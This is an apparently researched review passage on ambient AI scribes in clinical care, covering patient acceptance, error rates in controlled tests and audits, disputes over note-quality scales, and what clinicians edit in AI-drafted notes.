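Both California surveys included only English speakers. According to *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, over 26 million people in the United States prefer another language. These patients may have more reason to worry about what a scribe writes, since the same study found that scribes in simulated visits carried interpreters' mistakes into the notes. In Singapore, eight of the 39 patients answered in Mandarin, another Chinese language or Malay, too few to tell whether their views differed.

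The evidence also probably leaves out the patients with the most to fear from a record, who might include people who use illegal drugs or whose abusive partners could see the notes. Some Toronto doctors did not mention the scribe in very sensitive appointments, so those patients would not have been surveyed about it. In Singapore, doctors could exclude patients they considered unsuitable for the survey, such as those who had just received a poor prognosis. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* covered psychiatry, an obvious place to look for such patients, but used simulated patients, who were not revealing secrets of their own.

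Some people in vulnerable positions see a benefit in being recorded. *A digital advocate?* reports what rural people who had experienced homelessness thought about recording medical visits openly, without AI. Several thought a recording would make the doctor take them more seriously. One said that without the device, "it's a he said, she said". An AI scribe might not offer that protection if the hospital deletes the recording.

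The claim that patients accept AI scribes is therefore well supported only for older, English-speaking patients who agreed to the scribe and answered a survey. Most of them are content, but a substantial minority are not. The English poll suggests that the general public is evenly split.

### Age, ethnicity and the subject of the visit

Survey results differ on whether age makes a difference. At UC Davis, 20 of the 64 patients aged 18 to 30 (31%) expected a negative effect, compared with 18% of those over 50. *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, a survey about AI in health care generally, also found that people over 65 were more comfortable. But in Watford, eight of 21 patients aged 60 or over preferred that doctors not use AI at all, compared with four of 18 aged 18 to 44 and none of 15 aged 45 to 59. Recruitment methods may explain part of this. UC Davis recruited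 by email, which favors older people who are comfortable with technology, while the Watford researchers approached whoever was in the waiting room.

Ethnic differences were modest, and neither survey suggests that minority patients object more, though only 42 Black patients answered at UC Davis and 90 at Stanford. At UC Davis, 67% of Asian patients and 46% of White patients expected a positive effect. At Stanford, 86% of Asian patients found the scribe helpful, compared with 78% of Black patients and 74% of White patients. Leiserowitz and colleagues did not test their group differences statistically because their sample was unrepresentative.

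Differences by sex were more consistent. At Stanford, 84% of men and 76% of women who answered the question wanted the scribe again, and Healthwatch also found men more supportive. Its poll found that better-off people were more comfortable and disabled people were more skeptical. Some of that skepticism may come from experience. Healthwatch separately collected 44 stories from volunteers, including one from a patient with a communication disability whose AI-generated notes did not match what they had meant to say.

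The topic of the visit seems to matter much more than any of these characteristics. In the English poll, 48% were comfortable with a scribe during a routine health check, but only 29% when discussing sexual health, 28% mental health and 23% domestic abuse. Stanford found no significant difference between primary care and specialty visits, which is compatible with the poll because a primary care visit can be about a sore throat or a violent partner. A hospital that compares satisfaction between departments could therefore miss the visits in which patients are most uneasy.

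Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* describes research in which participants wanted clinicians to be free not to use the scribe in conversations about domestic abuse and other highly personal matters. Healthwatch recommends that clinicians turn the scribe off when a patient asks, but acknowledges that some patients may avoid the subject instead of asking.

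### Whether patients hold back

No published study appears to have directly measured whether patients tell their doctors less when a scribe is running. Most of the evidence comes from patients predicting their own behavior. In Watford, 16 of 54 patients agreed that they would be less open about their concerns and 24 disagreed. NYU Langone patients expected to censor themselves most about illicit activity. One patient who contacted Healthwatch learned only afterward that the doctor had used AI and "would not have shared some of what I did" had they known. That account is more concrete than a prediction, but it is still one person's description of what they would have done.

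The Dutch study comes closest to a measurement. Patients completed a questionnaire that included a 1-to-5 score for the absence of communication barriers. The average score was 0.03 points lower with the scribe (95% confidence interval from 0.22 lower to 0.17 higher), so any average effect was probably small.

That is only weakly reassuring, because most of the patients interviewed had not noticed the microphone or the software during the visit, and some doctors said they usually did not explain it. People who forget they are being recorded, or never understood that they were, have little reason to hold back. A large effect on a few patients may also barely change an average.

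Van Linschoten and colleagues also interviewed 48 patients. Most thought a scribe could be a barrier to discussing domestic violence, addiction or mental health, but most also said they had not felt inhibited themselves. A few who already found it hard to talk about psychological problems thought the scribe might make it slightly harder. The researchers found no differences by age, ethnic background or education, though most of the patients were well educated and from Western backgrounds.

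Notes written with the scribe contained about as many details of the patient's circumstances, such as risky behavior and family history, as notes written before it. This, too, is only indirect evidence that patients were as open as before, because a scribe may write down more of what a patient says, which could hide a drop in what patients are willing to say.

A direct test would be difficult because researchers would need to know what patients say when nobody is recording them. They could randomly assign visits to have a scribe or not, then ask patients in a confidential survey whether they had kept anything back.

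### The patient's own account

Even when a patient speaks freely, the note may include little of their story. In a review published in September 2026, Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh examined 27 articles on how health services introduce scribes. According to Medical Economics, they found that notes can leave out the patient's values, concerns and experience of being ill. For example, a note might record two weeks of breathlessness but not that the patient has become afraid to sleep alone. Notes also tend to leave out small talk, which can tell a doctor a good deal, and silences and sounds such as "um" and "hmm", which may signal doubt or discomfort.

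The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 13 of the 27 articles were empirical studies, and the reviewers acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. *Beyond Time Saved*, which proposes a broader way to evaluate scribes, treats the loss of narrative as a hypothesis to test rather than an established harm. Doctors also leave out much of a patient's story when they write notes themselves, and the review lists how scribes compare with existing ways of writing notes as an open question. Some of the Dutch patients expected a scribe's notes to be more detailed than their doctor's and less influenced by the doctor's interpretation.

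Scribes may also change how much patients get to say. Eleven of the 17 Toronto doctors whom Huang and colleagues studied described more flexible conversations. Some let patients move between topics, trusting the software to organize the note afterward. But one Dutch doctor became less inclined to make small talk because the summaries were less accurate when the conversation wandered.

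## Controlled tests of note accuracy

In a controlled test, researchers script or record a conversation, give it to several scribes, and compare each draft note with the words spoken. Every scribe gets the same conversation, so easier patients cannot make one product look better than another. Researchers can also ask clinicians to write notes from the same recording.

The method has drawbacks. Actors reading a script probably speak more clearly than sick people do, and they interrupt each other less. The tests also assess only the draft note, before any clinician has corrected it.

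Depending on the test, AI notes appear much worse than human notes, about as good, or slightly better. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three scribes in *One note in three* and found that omissions made up 23% of the errors, while three earlier tests had put the share between 54% and 86%. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers looked for errors and what they counted as an error.

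### Counting the errors

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two popular commercial scribes. The researchers, most of them from the US hospital system MedStar Health, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines, and a medical resident (a doctor in training) read the physician's. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then looked for errors, and two reviewers sorted them into four classes.

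| Error class | Meaning | Example | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is missing | An ear examination with no mention of which ear | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | The note contains something inappropriate or irrelevant | A drug "to help with flare ups" when the patient had mentioned no recent ones | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | The information is incorrect | A contrast agent linked to the wrong test | 4 | 6 |
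| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The information is correct but does not belong there | Heavy emphasis on steroid injections that did not matter | 4 | 15 |

The 44 notes contained 127 errors, an average of about three each, and 31 notes had at least one. The two products had nearly the same total but differed in the types of errors they made, which a hospital comparing only totals would miss. Omissions made up 83% of product A's errors and 54% of product B's, while a quarter of product B's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text. A doctor correcting product A's drafts would mostly need to remember what was missing, while one correcting product B's would have more text to delete or move.

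Omissions were also the most common error in other tests. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five AI scribes and graded the notes against lists of key elements. Omissions made up 76% of the errors. According to Federal Practitioner, the notes averaged three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm.

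The highest error count comes from a study by Kernberg and colleagues, who gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, reports that they found an average of 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions. That is about eight times the number Biro found per note, but the studies differed in how they looked for errors as well as in the software they used. Kernberg's experts checked each note against a list of everything it should contain, so every missing item counted, while Biro's residents recorded the errors they noticed.

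### AI notes and human notes

These error counts do not show whether a clinician would have done better. The largest comparison with people comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the US government's hospitals for veterans. Ashok Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

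epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that human notes scored higher than AI notes in all five cases. Out of 50, human notes averaged 42.2 and AI notes 34.8 in a chest pain case, 38.4 and 32.8 in a heart failure case, and 43.8 and 20.3 in a back pain case with background noise. AI notes were worse on all ten qualities rated, especially thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

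This is good evidence that the average draft from these tools was worse than a note a clinician wrote carefully. It is less useful to a hospital choosing a product, because the researchers' contracts kept them from interpreting results for individual vendors. Only three people wrote notes for each case, according to NEJM Clinician. They also had no patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than their usual ones.

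*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study by the scribe company Suki, found that its AI scribe's notes scored nearly as high as specialists' notes, averaging 4.20 out of 5 compared with 4.25. The study used 97 recordings of real visits from the company's database. For each visit, the scribe wrote one note and a specialist who had not been there wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians rated both notes without knowing which was which.

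The raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They still preferred the AI note more often (47% versus 39%), perhaps because it was usually more thorough and better organized.

It seems odd that a fifth of the physicians' notes contained hallucinations. Some were probably real mistakes, but raters may also have counted reasonable inferences, such as a diagnosis the doctor implied but didn't state. The difference between 31% and 20% is more informative than either figure alone because the same raters applied the same standard to both sets of notes. The result is also more credible because it was unflattering to the company that produced it.

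The comparison has other weaknesses. In each specialty, one physician wrote all the reference notes. Suki's staff used only recordings that contained nothing to identify the patient, and only 126 of the 930 visits they screened qualified. The notes date from October 2024, and Palm and colleagues called them somewhat outdated.

### The dispute over PDQI-9

Both comparisons used versions of PDQI-9, a nine-item scale for rating the quality of clinical notes. Raters score each item, such as accuracy, thoroughness or organization, from 1 to 5. The scale dates from 2012, before AI scribes existed, and its developers validated it on hospital admission notes. The VHA team used ten items, including freedom from hallucination and bias, while Suki's team dropped one of the original nine and added others. Because the versions differ, scores from different studies are hard to compare.

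A note's total quality score mixes accuracy with presentation, so a less accurate note can score higher overall. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial in which researchers compared 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. They were slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) but much better organized (4.67 against 3.89). In a study in the systematic review, notes from ChatGPT outscored both typed and dictated notes, although four of the 11 contained made-up elements.

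Suki's researchers now reject the scale themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook* describes a white paper in which the researchers analyzed 84 paired notes and found that reviewers disagreed about what counted as a hallucination. Kevin Wang, the company's chief medical officer, gives the example of a note that confuses latent tuberculosis, in which the patient still carries the infection, with tuberculosis that treatment has resolved. The error could change the patient's medication, but the note would read just as well.

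Suki is exploring its own rating system, so it has an interest in this argument. But there is independent evidence that PDQI-9 scores depend heavily on who gives them. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which two raters scored each of 220 emergency department notes. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, which means almost no relationship.

Palm and colleagues reported high agreement between their raters, but their statistic measures how close two scores are, not whether both raters prefer the same notes. If two raters each tossed a coin to decide whether a note got 4 or 5 points, their agreement on that statistic would still average about 0.88 out of 1.

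Disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain the VHA result, because six people rated each note and the human notes scored higher every time. A PDQI-9 score is reasonable evidence of whether clinicians find a note clear and useful, but weak evidence of whether it is accurate, so a hospital that wants to know how often its notes contain wrong doses has to count those errors.

### Accents, noise and interpreters

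Two of the VHA visits had speakers with accents, one had speakers wearing masks, and one had background noise. The gap between human and AI notes was especially wide with noise and with masks. But the noisy visit was also the only one about back pain, so the noise may not account for the whole 23.5-point gap. Playing the same visit with and without noise would show how much the noise mattered.

Tests in other settings also suggest that difficult conversations lower note quality. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* covers six products available in Canada. All produced good to excellent notes, though omissions persisted. Side conversations, extra speakers and complex conditions affected accuracy. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes a deliberate stress test in which notes had an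 average quality score of 36.2, lower than the scores researchers have reported from clinics. Van Linschoten and colleagues found that summaries in Dutch general practices were worse when patients switched between languages.

Interpreters add another source of error, because the scribe may record what the interpreter said instead of what the patient said. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two scribes on five visits, which three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out as patient, clinician and interpreter. The scripts contained 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes, of which 11 appeared in one scribe's notes and 12 in the other's.

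Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words were the most likely to reach the notes. One scribe repeated eight of these ten mistakes, and the other repeated all ten. For example, a patient's itchy throat became a burning throat in both notes. The scribes repeated only three and two of the ten mistakes in interpreting the clinician's words. One scribe was sometimes more accurate than the interpreter. When the interpreter left out that a child wheezed, that scribe still recorded the wheezing, apparently from the original Spanish.

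A correct note can also hide a dangerous interpreting mistake. In one visit, the clinician prescribed two Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes wrote six. The researchers correctly counted this as a mistake that did not reach the note, but a patient who followed the interpreter could take 50% more than the doctor intended, and nobody reading the note would know. In another visit, the interpreter did not translate a question about black stools, and both notes recorded that the patient had denied having them.

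Twenty scripted mistakes in one language pair are too few to give a reliable rate. The test still shows that checking a note against the clinician's memory may not be enough, because a clinician who does not speak Spanish remembers only what the interpreter said.

### An audit of three scribes

The most detailed account of scribe errors is an audit by Fox and colleagues from August 2026. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, in different formats. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated US outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40 themselves.

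AI models did most of the searching and checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times. In each of 11 passes, it looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the remaining pass it looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to keep.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately compared each remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. Both were instructed to reject a candidate if they could defensibly do so, and a third model decided when they disagreed. About one in ten candidates survived, leaving 618 from 177 notes (31.3% of the total). Because several passes could find the same mistake, the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

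Clinicians checked small samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician author confirmed 20 of 21 accepted errors, and a clinician outside the study confirmed all 12 in a separate sample. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. They may have tended to agree with any error they were shown, in which case the check proves little. If they were right, the models rejected real errors and the 31.3% figure is too low.

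The largest group of errors, 111 findings, involved allergies and medications. In one chest pain consultation, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another 93 findings involved invented names or sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

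In ten consultations, including telephone calls, Scribes B and C also recorded physical examinations that never took place. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. A doctor reading the note later would think a colleague had seen the rash, when the patient had only described it.

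Other types of error included diagnoses that the clinician had told the patient but Scribe A left out, exact dates in place of "yesterday", and planned tests recorded as done. Most of these errors would look normal to someone who had not heard the conversation. Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to check allergies, medications, examinations, diagnoses and completed tests with particular care before signing.

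The scribes had no patient records, which in many hospitals would supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. None of the consultations involved a real patient. The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations, since the share ranged from 43.4% of notes on the British consultations to 13.5% on ten of the researchers' own scripts.

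The audit is also a poor basis for ranking the products. Scribe A had errors in 21.3% of its notes, compared with 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but Scribe A received written transcripts while the others worked from audio. The audit included no clinician-written notes, so it cannot show whether doctors would have made fewer errors. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but they used none of its products to measure the errors and published their method in full.

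### Why published error rates disagree

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instruction they had given the reviewing models. They had Claude Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes. The original, skeptical instruction was to reject anything doubtful. The new, everyday instruction was to keep any error a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

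| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, skeptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, skeptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreaker, skeptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, everyday | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of these notes that contained an error could be given as 28% or 97%, and a vendor could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second. Neither is the true rate, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a minor or arguable problem is an error. Even under the same skeptical instruction, switching from one model to the other roughly doubled the share of notes with an error.

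The standard also changes which errors seem most common. Text under the wrong heading, for example, is worth fixing but easy to excuse. Claude and GPT together verified only 4.3% of the sampled candidates of this type under the skeptical instruction, while Claude verified 88.5% under the everyday instruction.

Omissions are also easy to excuse, because a reviewer can look up whether anyone mentioned a drug but has to judge whether a missing detail belonged in the note. Across the audit, the models verified 24.6% of candidates for invented content but 6.1% of those for omissions. They also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, even where a reader might not look. This helps explain why the audit found a much lower share of omissions than earlier tests did. The share also depends on the product, since the same reviewers in Biro's study found very different shares for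 two scribes.

Error rates in studies by scribe vendors also depend on how errors are judged. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which the share of content flagged as hallucinated fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when researchers accepted clinically reasonable inferences. In another, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2% of the same notes.

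A vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences. This rate can't be compared directly with the finding of errors in 31% of notes, because one is measured per sentence and the other per note. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about a quarter of notes would have at least one. The real share would probably be lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same notes.

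A hospital comparing products should therefore test them on the same conversations, with the same reviewers and instructions, and count errors in the same unit. This need not be expensive, since the audit's search and verification cost about $530 in model fees. But a sample of 115 notes, like this experiment's, would be too small to distinguish between two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

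### AI checkers that miss omissions

AI models did much of the audit, and a companion paper tested how well they could check every note before a clinician signs it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) required notes with errors the researchers could be certain of. Public collections of clinician-written notes were unsuitable because all 98 notes the researchers examined differed from their transcripts in at least one way that mattered.

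They repaired these notes, added some of their own, and then made flawed copies. They removed one fact from 293 of the copies they tested and added or altered something in the other 202. They tried eight versions of an AI checker, which had the transcript and gave each note a score or a verdict. Counting ties as half, a checker that could not distinguish a flawed copy from its original would rate the original higher about 50% of the time. The checkers rated the original higher 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

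In a clinic, a checker would not have a perfect version of the note for comparison. When the researchers asked the checkers to judge, yes or no, whether a note was accurate and complete, they flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the notes without one. A clinician would soon learn to ignore such warnings. Rewording the instructions or asking the checker eight times instead of once did not solve the problem, probably because an omission leaves no text for the checker to examine.

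The checker worked better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. On real scribes' notes, the researchers had to reset the warning threshold before either version was useful.

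Better models may narrow the gap. The eight basic checkers used one family of models with extended reasoning turned off, to keep costs down. A Gemini model with some reasoning caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, but was still much better at spotting additions and alterations. Composo's checker had the same weakness as the others, so the researchers probably did not design the test to favor their company.

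The audit also used AI models to find errors, so this result affects how to read it. One of the 12 passes looked specifically for omissions, but the models may still have missed many. Fox and colleagues say the audit probably undercounts them.

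## Errors and corrections in notes from real visits

Controlled tests assess only the draft note, but in real visits a clinician has to correct and sign it. Studies of these visits have measured which errors clinicians notice in drafts and how much of the text they change. They did not count the errors clinicians miss, so nobody knows how often a scribe's mistakes end up in signed notes.

### The UC Davis pilot

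During a trial in July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians in UC Davis Health's outpatient clinics used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The physicians filled in a short survey about 356 of the drafts (4.7%), all from their own visits and usually on the same day. They recorded any errors they noticed and rated the harm each could do if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

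| Error | What the survey asked, in short | Drafts with the error | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Is anything missing that you would have included yourself? | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | Did the AI make up something that nobody discussed? | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | Did the AI wrongly include something from the conversation, or attribute it to the wrong person? | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
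| Bias | Could the note's contents or gaps lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group? | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. They rated at least one error 4 or 5 in 19 drafts (5.3%). One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another included an incorrect instruction to stay on the same dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and a third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. Milder errors included a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more often serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions).

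The 5.3% is a rough figure. Even with a random sample of 356 drafts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. This sample wasn't random, because the physicians were early adopters and most of them rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. Each physician also judged severity on their own. One draft that wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes got a 4, while the missing CT scan got a 5.

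The survey defined an omission broadly, as anything missing that the physician would have written, including examination findings that nobody had said aloud. Some of the 18% may therefore not be the scribe's mistakes. But the physicians checked the drafts from memory, not against transcripts, so they probably overlooked some errors. Fox and colleagues, whose audit did use transcripts, found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The two figures are close, but the studies defined and looked for omissions so differently that the agreement may be a coincidence.

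### How many serious errors physicians might have signed

The scribe's vendor supplied edit rates for 960 of the pilot's notes, calculated as the number of words the physician added, replaced or deleted, divided by the length of the finished note. The median rate was 9.0%, and the middle half of the rates fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians made no changes to 143 notes (14.9%).

If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts had a potentially serious error, that would be about 400 drafts. If physicians were as likely to leave those drafts unedited as any others, they would have signed 14.9% of them, or about 60, without changes.

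The true number of unedited notes with a serious error could well be lower, because unedited drafts are probably better than average. Good drafts need no edits, and a physician who notices an instruction to start the wrong drug will presumably delete it. If physicians read every draft carefully and caught every serious error, the number would be zero.

But more than 60 signed notes could contain a serious error, because physicians can edit a note and still miss the error. In this example, they edited the other 340 drafts, but they may have corrected a misspelled name and left a wrong dose. If they missed the serious error in a quarter of those drafts, another 85 signed notes would contain one. The estimate of 400 also leaves out serious errors that physicians overlooked while filling in the survey.

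Taylor and colleagues had not yet compared physicians' ratings with the edit rates, so they could not say what happened to the drafts with serious errors. But their results suggest that edit rates are a poor measure of errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists found nothing wrong with any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet the median edit rate for 21 notes in their specialty was 34.4%, about four times the rate in family medicine. They seem to have rewritten a lot of text they considered free of errors.

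### What clinicians change

Guo, Hu and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, examined these edits in more detail in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026). They compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians, who used one of two commercial scribes. They found 1,804 edits, of which 855 replaced text, 556 added it and 393 deleted it. They then grouped neighboring edits into 713 passages and labeled what had changed in each.

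Most edits concerned clinical facts. Clinicians changed details of tests, procedures or orders in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, and a passage could fall into more than one category. One clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Others changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit or corrected which joint was affected. Changes of wording were much less common. Clinicians swapped everyday words for medical terms, or the reverse, in 7.2% of the passages and adjusted the note's warmth or politeness in 3.1%.

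A change to a clinical fact does not necessarily correct an error. One hand surgeon replaced a general description with measurements for particular fingers, which made the note more useful to another surgeon even if the draft was accurate. Guo and colleagues had no recordings, so they could not tell which edits corrected mistakes or whether the clinicians' versions were right. They counted one clinician's change from "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc" as a terminology change, but those phrases can describe different conditions, so the clinician may have been correcting the diagnosis.

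The sample also included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it shows what they changed but not how often drafts need changes.

### Why they change it

The Irvine team interviewed 30 clinicians in January and February 2026 to find out why they edit AI-drafted notes (*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Half worked in primary care and half in other specialties, and nearly all had used the scribe Abridge in more than 50 visits.

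Fewer clinicians mentioned accuracy than any other reason for editing notes. Seventeen mentioned it, compared with 26 for making the note more professional or quicker to read, 25 for adding detail their specialty needed, and 25 for meeting billing or legal requirements. These counts don't show how often clinicians edited for each reason. The interviewers had also shown them examples of typical edits, which may have prompted some answers.

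The accuracy problems they described could be serious. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as part of the patient's own history. Another included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy order, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. When a specialist prescribed a drug for an overactive bladder, the draft linked the drug to recurrent urinary infections, which made the treatment look inappropriate.

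Clinicians also added details the draft had left out, especially symptoms the patient had denied. These can matter as much as the symptoms a patient reports. For example, meningitis is less likely if a patient with a headache has no fever or stiff neck, and a later doctor will want to know that somebody asked about them.

Edits for billing are harder to interpret, because an edit that satisfies the insurer may make the signed note less faithful to the conversation than the draft was. A neurosurgeon made sure notes recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before they approve an operation. An oncology clinician said that billing rules required the note to "list everything" about a consent discussion, in more detail than clinicians naturally use with patients.

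Several clinicians complained that the scribe made their conclusions sound too certain. "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive," one said. A larger Irvine study partly supports this. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, searched 62,811 note sections for words that express uncertainty, such as "likely" and "possible". In the text they replaced, clinicians added such words in 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of them from 3,135.

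Clinicians' edits added caution more often than they removed it, but many did remove it. The word list was also crude, since it included "or" and "if". Added caution doesn't always mean the draft was wrong, either. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection in case the diagnosis changed.

A study from Abridge provides further evidence that clinicians edit notes for reasons other than the scribe's mistakes. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, used AI models to analyze the assessment and plan from 30,000 US visits between 2023 and 2026. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change with no support in the scribe's input. The clinician might have seen a new test result or examined the patient without describing the findings. Abridge has an interest in showing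 that many edits are not its software's fault, but the estimate fits the Amazon study, in which most missing facts had never come up in the conversation.

The finding also matters because vendors can train their models on clinicians' edits. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, the models learned to add unsupported details. Filtering out the unsupported edits before training largely avoided the problem.

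### Heavy and light editors

Clinicians differ widely in how much they edit. At UC Davis, the average edit rate ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. At Irvine, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how much they changed the number of everyday health terms in their drafts (*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*). There were 175 moderate editors and 28 heavy editors, who cut an average of 133 such terms per section. The other four showed no change in any section.

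Those four may have accepted every draft unchanged, but this measure cannot prove it. Cho and colleagues counted terms from a dictionary, so they might have missed edits by a clinician who corrected only a dose or a date. The three groups did not differ significantly by specialty, which suggests that personal habits matter more than specialty.

A clinician who edits little may speak in a way that produces good drafts, have lower standards for prose, or not be reading the drafts, and edit logs do not show which. Similarly, a falling edit rate could mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking. This is a problem for hospitals that want to monitor edit rates as a safeguard.

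The logs also don't show errors that nobody noticed. If a draft says that a patient takes 50 mg of a drug and the clinician doesn't change it, the log looks the same whether the patient said 50 or 15. To find these errors, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings or reliable transcripts of the same visits. But many hospitals delete the recordings, and a transcript can repeat the original mishearing.

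### Why reviewers miss errors

Clinicians who review AI drafts catch some errors. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, the survey of UK general practitioners, scribe users commonly reported noticing them. *For the record*, a review of 57 studies by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. An AI scribe's errors may be harder to catch, because they tend to read naturally, while misheard words often look wrong on the page.

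Automation bias may also make clinicians less careful. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people tend to rely too much on automated systems when they are busy or short of time. They also monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. Both conditions apply to scribes, because clinicians adopt them to cope with a heavy workload and most drafts contain no serious error. AHRQ also notes that clinicians may have to review drafts less carefully to get the promised time savings.

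An experiment with mammograms shows how strong the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

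The effect may be larger or smaller with scribes. A mammogram can be ambiguous, and the suggestion may have influenced the radiologists before they had made up their minds. A clinician who reviews a note took part in the conversation and may already have a firm view of what the patient has. But the clinician often has to rely on memory of the visit, while the radiologists had all the evidence in front of them. At UC Davis, physicians typically rated their drafts about four hours after the visit, when they may have seen many other patients.

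### Spotting what is missing

Sorin and Klang (2026) write in *AI Scribe Safety* that "notes do not show omissions". A clinician reading a note can question a statement that the patient takes methadone, but if the note leaves out the patient's weight loss, the clinician has to remember it unaided.

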